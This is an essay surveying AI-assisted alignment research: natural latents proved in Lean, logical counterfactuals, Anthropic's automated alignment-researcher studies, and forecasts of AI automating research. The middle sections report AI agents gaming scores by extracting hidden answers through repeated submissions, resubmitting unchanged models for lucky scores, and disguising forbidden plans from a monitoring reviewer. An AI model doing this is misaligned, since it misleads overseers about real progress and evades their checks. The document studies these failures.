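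| What Λ records | Mediation error: information the messages still share, given Λ | Redundancy error: uncertainty about Λ after seeing only the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 |
| The whole first message | 0 | 1 bit |
| Whether the lamp is on | 0 | 0 |

Only the state of the lamp meets both conditions. If Λ records nothing, the matching first digits remain unexplained. If Λ is the whole first message, it includes interference that the second camera did not pick up.

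Suppose Alice's variable is the state of the lamp. Any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation must also determine that state. If it sometimes left open whether the lamp was on, each message would still reveal the answer, so one message would help predict the other, which mediation rules out.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either whole message as his variable, because each satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both possibilities, each message alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

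This could matter a lot for safety. If harm were a natural latent, an AI could think in completely alien concepts, and its variables would still determine whether someone had been harmed. But the theorem wouldn't help anyone find this information in a neural network. It also assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the observations, which might not be true of an AI that predicts much better than people do. And somebody would first have to show that harm meets the two conditions, which it may not, since some sets of observations have no natural latent.

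Real observations are also noisy. If each camera misreports the lamp 1% of the time, a single message leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on, and a 10% error rate leaves about 0.47 bits. The theorems allow for such noise. If Alice's variable nearly meets the conditions, Bob's variable leaves only a little uncertainty about hers.

### A conjecture that AI helped to prove

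A looser version of redundancy requires only that once you have seen one observation, the other adds no information about Λ. Suppose Λ records the state of the lamp and also a coin flip in another room. Neither message reveals the coin flip, so Λ fails the original condition. It meets the looser one, because the second message adds no information about the flip either. Wentworth and Lorell call variables that meet the looser condition stochastic natural latents, and those that meet the original one deterministic.

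In this example it is easy to turn the stochastic latent into a deterministic one by dropping the coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar is possible even when the conditions hold only approximately. In its final form, the conjecture is that there is a constant *C*, the same for every pair of observations, such that

error of the best deterministic latent ≤ *C* × error of any stochastic latent,

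where each error is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. The result would let researchers use the looser condition, which is easier to test for in data, and still end up with a variable that each observation determines.

They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025. Four months later they published their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on it.

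Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof for about 20 hours before finding that it was wrong, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step was supposed to increase the error by at most a small multiple, but in some cases it increased the error without limit. They then tried to prove the conjecture and failed, though their numerical searches suggested that the conjecture was true, with a constant of about 1.82. In January 2026 they guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove it in a year or two.

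Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a Lean proof with a constant of 1771, after about a month of trying different ways to use frontier AI models. Contributors have since reduced the constant to 96. One has also published a Lean proof that it can't be below about 1.948, so the numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

There is good evidence that the theorem has the intended meaning. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, without seeing Lorell's version. Lorell's proof, with a little code to connect the two versions, also proved the earlier version, and Comparator accepted the result.

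A later extension shows why such checks are useful. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a bound for any number of observations, then noticed that it applied to the wrong kind of latent. They wanted Λ to be recoverable from any single observation, but the theorem covered variables whose recovery might require all but one of the observations. Lean could not catch this mismatch, because the theorem was true. The contributor fixed the problem by proving further bounds.

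Claude Opus 5 also found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture. One contributor disliked adding the errors together and had hoped to show that the deterministic latent could have a mediation error no larger than the stochastic latent's, with only the redundancy error growing by a constant factor.

The counterexample uses a coin flip and a noisy copy of it. The latent Λ reveals the original flip one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 1% smaller than if it were always blank, and its redundancy error is tiny because it is almost always blank. A deterministic latent can't use outside randomness to be blank 99% of the time. If it is always blank, its mediation error is slightly too large. If it isn't, its redundancy error is at least 100 times that of the stochastic latent. If Λ reveals the flip one time in a million instead, the factor becomes a million,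 so no constant factor works. The contributor accepted that the conjecture was false and moved on to a weaker one.

The main proof has been less useful for understanding. Lorell thought it too ugly to write out in prose and had not studied its details carefully. He hopes for a simpler proof with a constant close to the true one, because a proof that gives a constant in the hundreds probably doesn't depend on whatever makes the theorem true.

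### Logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An AI system that knows its own code could need such claims to make ordinary decisions, because a program's output is a mathematical fact, like the value of 7 × 8. If the system will turn left, the statement that it turns right is mathematically false, but the system still has to consider what would happen if it turned right.

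Standard logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction. If 7 × 8 were 54, then 54 would equal 56, so 0 would equal 2, and it would follow that every number equals every other.

The difficulty can lead a program to make a bad choice by valid reasoning. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and has unlimited time to think. Its designer tells it to look for a proof of this sentence, *S*:

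If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The rule seems harmless, because surely nobody can prove *S*. But the program takes the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true. The second half is also true, because it is an "if … then" statement with a false condition.
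3. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The program's logical system can prove this by going through the same steps.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.

*S* therefore has a proof, and it contains no mathematical mistake for a proof checker to find. The designer's mistake was to treat "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as information about what would happen if the agent took the $10.

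Löb's theorem can also have welcome results. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. Researchers have now formalized this kind of game in Lean, with an automated pipeline that writes the proofs of cooperation. They could do so because everyone agrees on what it means for FairBot to cooperate.

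No such agreement exists for counterfactuals. Everyone agrees that the program should take the $10, so any good theory must give that answer. But suppose that two copies of a program play a game. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $4 and the other gets nothing. The program defects, and people disagree about how much a copy would have received if it had cooperated.

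Cooperating would pay $3 and look better than defecting if the counterfactual changes both copies, but it would pay nothing and look worse if only one changes. Decision theorists disagree about which answer is right. The question is even harder if the second program is a translation of the first into another programming language, or gives a different output in one case out of a million. A prover could work out the payoffs under any rule for how far the change should spread, but it couldn't determine which rule is correct.

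Causal models handle ordinary counterfactuals by replacing a single mechanism and leaving the others alone, as when a smoke machine produces smoke without a fire. Arithmetic has no separate mechanism that makes 7 × 8 equal 56, so there is nothing to replace.

A good definition might still turn up. Researchers once had a similarly vague question about how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Logical induction answers it by treating confidence in a statement as the price of a stock, and requiring that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. This gave researchers something definite to prove. Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of counterfactuals, because an agent may be supposing a statement it already knows is false, and the price of a disproved statement falls to zero.

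### What agent theorists have used AI for

Lorell and his collaborators had low expectations of AI before the August proof. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one collaborator reported that Lorell tried to give an AI model work about once a day. According to the collaborator, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They sometimes combined a few such facts into a technical proof, and they had greatly sped up coding. They were almost always useless on anything novel, producing relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense. When another participant asked whether the newer Fable and Sol models were different, the reply was that it was too early to tell.

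The August proof goes well beyond combining a few known facts, but AI was still unreliable for such work. Another researcher spent weeks prompting Fable to prove the same conjecture. Fable found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, and the researcher gave up without knowing how much of the work was valid.

AI can also produce new research problems. While Lionel Levine was writing his survey, which invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. Levine offered these problems as a starting point for collaboration when he announced the Math for AI Safety repository.

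Two problems in the survey show what a well-posed question looks like in this field. One is to find how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate. The other is to find how many samples of an agent's behaviour are needed to recover its model of the world, since Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes unlimited exact data. Both are precise enough for an AI to attempt because they extend theorems people had already proved. A hundred pages of such problems could give provers plenty of work without showing which answers matter.

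There are also plans to use AI on the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents from learning theory. One proposal on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, is to translate work by Kosoy, Wentworth and others into Lean for $7,000 to $30,000. A person would write all the definitions and theorem statements, and AI would write most of the proofs. This division is sensible because the applicant has seen Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The applicant concedes that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds the field back more than a lack of proofs.

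Resolution, a nonprofit, is making the largest bet on AI help. It hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million for alignment theory and experiments, with heavy use of automation. Its founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think AI models have worse judgement about this than the best human researchers, so they plan to organize the work around human judgement.

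In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni were joining Resolution, partly to try to speed up their research with AI. He is unsure how much AI will help. He also thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay superintelligence.

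### Whether concepts or proofs are the bottleneck

In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued on LessWrong that AI systems good at mathematics would give safety researchers a special opportunity, partly because proofs might become easy to produce before AI could do most AI research. Several people replied that proofs were not what the field lacked.

One critic knew of basically no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with the risks from advanced AI. The critic thought turning a scientific or philosophical problem into mathematics is usually most of the work of solving it, and that nobody has a general method for it. Economists and physicists, for instance, have few precise mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them. Another critic thought alignment needed better conceptual insight more than additional guarantees. An AI could be superhuman at proving things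 but poor at inventing concepts.

Kumar agreed that conceptual insight was needed, but argued that making proofs easier to produce would help people find it. A physicist could test many more sets of axioms, and a moral philosopher could quickly see what a theory implies. Kumar also thought that problems differ in how close they are to a usable formal statement. The problem of breaking a neural network into circuits is fairly close to having one, while the question of whether different moral views would converge is probably too far from one for formal tools to help yet.

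The work on natural latents supports much of Kumar's case. Wentworth and Lorell had their definitions and a precise conjecture, but the lack of a proof delayed them for months. If they had been able to check their 2025 argument in Lean at the time, they would have learned at once that a step failed, instead of building on it until two other people found the flaw. Claude's counterexample fits Kumar's argument even better, because it let a researcher discard one version of an idea and look for a better one.

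But the critics are right that the theorem does little for safety by itself. A contributor who used a lot of AI compute on the conjecture doubted it was particularly important to the wider programme. Someone still has to find out whether the concepts that matter for safety are natural latents, and whether a neural network's variables meet the theorem's assumptions. Proofs can't help with either question until someone decides which observations to use and what counts as harm.

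Kumar's argument is weaker for logical counterfactuals. Provers can eliminate bad definitions. The argument about the $5 and the $10 shows that an agent shouldn't equate what would happen with what it can prove, and an AI might find many more arguments like it. But these arguments only work when people recognize the result as absurd, as they do when a program takes $5 over $10. In the game between two copies, a prover could show that a definition favours cooperation, but researchers would disagree about whether this supports the definition or refutes it.

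AI might help here by proposing concepts. Ruthenis suspects that language models may be persistently bad at this, because they produced a result as big as the one on fluid flow before they produced even a small conceptual insight. The strange new code in the Unique Games proof is some evidence against this view, but it served a precise goal.

One of Kumar's critics suggested testing whether AI lacks the ability to invent concepts by looking for problems that AI tries and fails to solve but people later solve. Agent theory would be a poor place to look, because few of its problems are defined precisely enough for anyone to agree that they have been solved.

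## Experiments with a score: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agent theorists often can't tell whether a new definition is better than the last one. But in some experimental alignment work, a computer can score each attempt within hours, and AI agents can do most of the research alone. Anthropic published two studies of this kind of work in 2026.

### Training a strong model with a weaker one

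People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model supplies the answers a stronger one learns from. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had about eight times as many parameters (learned numbers) as the weak one, and its main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

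The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. A training method that gets the strong model to 70% would score 0.5.

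Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents then spent five days proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. A server scored their predictions without showing them the correct answers. Their best method scored 0.97, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing costs.

One of the simpler methods, which scored 0.75, deals with mistakes in the weak model's answers. It favours training examples whose answers fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples, and discards the worst half. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but they could follow it. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

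People gave each agent only a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without different directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt progress, because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

The comparison with people makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, and they tuned old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data.

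Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method that had scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

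### Ways of gaming the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the research problem. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

The agents also worked out some of the hidden answers. An agent would change only one prediction and submit again. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

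None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Although it had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, people still needed to inspect the agents' methods.

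### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train one kind of bad behaviour out of a small open model. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which made the answers much harder to extract. They could not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers, and a monitor read their code before training began. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and each team had up to 48 hours.

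The measure of success was "safety headroom closed". On each benchmark, or standard test, this is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the headroom.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the results and taking the cube root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom gets 40% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall result is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one.

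| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% |
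| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

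The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected deception method, developed on a model with about 2 billion parameters, also improved honesty in a model 4.5 times larger. These results are better evidence that the methods generalize than the April study produced, although the larger model is still tiny compared with frontier models.

The models' other abilities declined somewhat. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but their tests could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

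In a trial closer to real AI development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. Sonnet 5 was optimizing against the same audit, so the real difference between the two versions may be larger.

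### The comparison with experienced researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%.

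But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The agents' main advantage there may have been the chance to experiment.

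Starting with a human researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. The 30 runs that began this way did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that when a test takes half an hour, a good first idea matters little, because the agents can find another.

A second AI system checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and the researchers excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which it found some. In 26 of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The true rate could be higher, since the second system might have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid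 detection.

### Why Arcadia Impact's researchers saw little benefit

Arcadia Impact's alignment team built a similar system for its own researchers, but few of them used it. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) explains that the system worked well on narrow tasks with clear scores, which the team rarely had. By the time a project had a well-defined number to improve, most of the work was done. The researchers spent most of their time thinking about possible threats, designing experiments and deciding what the results meant. The agents were extremely good at running well-specified experiments but very poor at interpreting them or choosing the next question.

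This is one team's experience with its own software, and Arcadia Impact did not time its researchers with and without the system. It also acknowledges that AI companies' systems may behave differently. But its explanation fits Anthropic's results. The measure used in the April study had existed since 2023, and most of the August benchmarks came from published papers. Anthropic's researchers still had to choose the benchmarks and check them by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. The $18,000 bill for the April study does not include the work of choosing its problem and designing its tests.

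The team's earlier case studies, in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, show what can happen when the score is poor. In one, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and an AI judge scored each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. Asking them to do good science had little effect, because their original instructions were to maximize the score.

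Arcadia Impact changed the original instructions to tell agents in its system that the score was only an imperfect guide and that the goal was good science. The agents then gamed the score less often but focused excessively on careful checks of uninteresting questions.

In the most successful case study, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so it stopped being useful. They then made harder tests for themselves and found a method that passed those too. A second run went much the same way. So agents can sometimes replace the score they are given with a better one, at least when the purpose is clear and it is obvious how to make the test harder.

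### Theory problems that already have a score

Some theoretical work resembles the tasks in Anthropic's studies. A proof checker can score a proof, and sampling can score the estimates in ARC's contest. A proof checker is in some ways better than a benchmark, because resubmitting a bad proof will never get it accepted by luck. But a nearly correct proof gets no credit, so agents may have to split a theorem into smaller ones before they can see progress.

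Agents can also improve a constant in a theorem. Contributors cut the constant in the natural latents theorem from 1771 to 96. This constant works like a benchmark score, and Lean checks every claimed improvement. Agents could keep lowering it for months without learning whether natural latents are the right concept for alignment.

There is no such score for a definition. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like writing one "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for AI's lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. That is plausible for training methods, which agents can test in half an hour. A thousand definitions of deception would be much less useful, because someone would still have to decide which was best.

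*AI safety isn't so unique* argues, more hopefully, that researchers in many other fields also have trouble judging the value of their work and also need conceptual breakthroughs. AI companies therefore have good reason to train models that can cope with these difficulties. If they succeed, agent theorists would benefit too, though Arcadia Impact's experience suggests that current models are still far from able to do so.

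### What a score for a definition would need

Researchers may be able to turn some unscored problems into scored ones. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes this for alignment auditing, the search for hidden problems in AI models. Researchers would agree on a standard set of test cases, and a new tool would count as progress if it helped AI agents do better on them.

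Something similar might work for a definition of having a goal. Researchers could train many small networks to navigate mazes. A candidate definition would need to come with a procedure for identifying each network's goal. The score would be how often the identified goal correctly predicted where the network went in a new maze. This would be better than checking whether the procedure found the goal the researchers intended, since a network may have learned a different one. For example, a network trained on mazes where the cheese is always in the top corner might have learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

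This score has an obvious loophole. The easiest way to predict what a network will do is to run a copy of it, which would give perfect predictions but explain nothing. The rules would have to require a short statement of the goal, and someone would have to set the length limit.

The August study had a similar loophole, because a model can look safe by refusing to answer. In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents optimize one jailbreak benchmark at a time and rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom, while the accepted ones closed only 28.6%. In the worst case, a model answered 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this problem and set a limit on refusals in advance. A theorist would have to anticipate the equivalent trick for a definition, and the April study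 suggests that people are bad at predicting such tricks.

The test should also include several kinds of task, some hidden from the agents. When one team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom. On two others the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one and hardly changed on the other. A definition tested only on mazes might fail just as badly on networks that play chess or answer questions.

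Researchers could also test the AI's judgement instead of the definition. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff, so that people know the results but the training data doesn't include them. An AI could, for example, choose among definitions that theorists were considering at the time. But it may take decades to learn which definition was fruitful, so there would be few recent cases to test.

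### How a poor score would mislead

The easiest way to score definitions would be to have an AI judge rate them. Suppose agents submit 150 equally good definitions, and the judge's ratings out of 100 have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-rated definition will then typically score about 13 points above its true value and look like a breakthrough.

Rating the best ones again would expose this kind of luck, but not a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge preferred definitions with impressive mathematics, for example, the agents would produce more and more of it, and each new rating would seem to confirm that they were making progress. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that if training rewards AI for research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. They expect the problem to grow when agents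 invent their own measures, because a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

Even a fairly good score may be useful only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on deception methods from different parts of the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The agents' work to get from the middle to the top therefore brought no measurable improvement on the audit. Similarly, for prompt injection, nearly all the gain came by the middle of the ranking. This evidence is limited to four methods for each of two failures, but it suggests that in theoretical research, agents could use an imperfect score to eliminate the many clearly bad definitions, and people could choose among the rest.

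The people choosing a definition of a goal could test it fairly only on cases where the right answer is known or can be measured, such as a small network in a maze. Alignment researchers want such a definition mainly for very capable AI systems, whose behaviour in the most dangerous situations nobody can safely test. A definition could pass every test on small networks and still fail in those situations, much as a method that scored 0.78 in the April study barely improved Claude Sonnet 4.

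## Whether theory can advance faster than AI capabilities

Yudhister Kumar's May 2026 argument about cheap proofs was also an argument about timing:

1. By early 2027, AI will be nearly superhuman at mathematics, able to prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than experts can.
2. AI will automate AI research more slowly than mathematics.
3. There will therefore be a period in which people's ability to verify and understand AI systems grows faster than the systems' capabilities.

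Kumar cited forecasts that put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in December 2028, so the period would last nearly two years.

The first premise came true a few months early, with OpenAI's October manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. OpenAI's model still failed on most of the problems it tried, but experts had also failed on most of them.

### How much AI research AI now does

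The evidence on the second premise comes mainly from Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

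The index has an obvious weakness because Anthropic drew the roughly 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had its own Claude models judge how automated they were. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

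The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Outsiders can't check the conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The assessment still changed some prominent forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the group's most bullish member gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).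 Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no people by the end of 2028, according to Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*.

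Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's estimate of ARC's odds of success dates from August, before METR's assessment.

These forecasts are unstable. In the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration the group now infers from METR's figures, so either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

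Kumar seems to have been right about the order, since AI can now solve famous open problems but still can't do AI research without people. The length of this period is much less certain. If it began with the October manuscripts, it would end between 4 and 20 months later, based on the methods in the November forecast.

### How much faster a whole programme would go

Even a long period might not be enough. The third premise doesn't follow from the other two, because proofs are only part of the work of understanding AI systems.

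Suppose a piece of theory takes ten hours, of which six go on proofs and four on deciding what to prove. If AI does the proofs 50 times faster, the six hours shrink to about seven minutes, but the other four hours remain. The job now takes a little over four hours, so it goes about 2.4 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the speed-up for the whole is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

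Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Here are two cases with *s* = 50:

- If *p* is 60%, the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.012) ≈ 2.4.
- If *p* is 90%, the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.018) ≈ 8.5.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *s* for alignment theory, but they show why better provers soon stop helping. Even if proofs took no time, the speed-ups would rise only to 2.5 and 10. A programme that would take people 20 years would still take eight years in the first case and two in the second.

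Software verification provides one of the few real estimates. The developers of the blockchain proof expected AI to speed up their own work more than fourfold, but people in their field already knew how to write the specification.

Kumar's reply to this kind of calculation is that cheap proofs would speed up the remaining work too, because theorists could discard bad definitions sooner. If this halved the time spent deciding what to prove, the first speed-up would rise from 2.4 to

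1 / (0.2 + 0.012) ≈ 4.7.

Claude's counterexample in the natural latents work saved time in this way, but AI can also create work for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If theorists had to spend two extra hours checking AI output in the ten-hour example, the speed-up would be only 1 / (0.6 + 0.012) ≈ 1.6.

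Theory has an advantage over ordinary research here because a proof checker can replace much of the human review. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as a thousand people could read. With the Signal proofs, people only have to review the specifications and processor descriptions, and the checker verifies the rest. A checker can't review proposed definitions, so people would still have to read those.

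### Africa's four categories of alignment research

How much work AI can take over depends on the kind of work. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) divides alignment research into four categories and predicts the order in which AI will automate them.

| Category | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
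| B. Open-ended technical work | Finding a new proof strategy | AI can take on week-long experimental projects by about mid-2027 |
| C. Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles the speed, with no larger change within 18 months |
| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which research direction matters | Probably the last to go |

Africa thought most alignment programmes were stuck at formalization. Three of the five research agendas considered in the essay explicitly said they had not found the right precise questions.

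Later evidence mostly supports the prediction for category A. In Anthropic's August study, AI agents trained away alignment failures with little human help once people had chosen the benchmarks. The company's index suggests that much of its other research still needs people, but the 12 months don't end until March 2027.

The clearest mistake concerns mathematics. Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, partly because models scored about as well on hard mathematics problems as on open-ended engineering. Seven months later, OpenAI's model was finding new proof strategies for problems that experts had failed to solve. AI was doing this category B work while people were still closely involved in much experimental research.

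The essay's own criteria help explain the surprise. According to the essay, AI automates a task sooner when the task is well specified and its results are easy to check, and proving a theorem in Lean meets both criteria. The essay also warned that progress might come in sudden bursts, especially if verification improved.

The prediction about formalization has held up so far. AI proved the natural latents conjecture, but Wentworth and Lorell had already defined natural latents. Arcadia Impact found agents very poor at choosing the next question. But the 18 months don't end until September 2027, and Africa acknowledged that the evidence on this category was thin. A doubling of speed would fit the more hopeful calculation above, in which the whole programme goes 4.7 times faster.

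The forecast could fail on category D. A company couldn't replace all its researchers with AI unless the AI had good judgement about what to try next. When Lifland and colleagues fit their model to METR's estimate, the typical result is that AI already had the judgement of a median AI researcher in September 2026. They infer this from how fast progress seems to be, so it could easily be wrong.

Even if it is right, good judgement about AI capabilities may not carry over to alignment theory, where no benchmark score shows which definitions are promising.

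### The same AI speeds up capabilities

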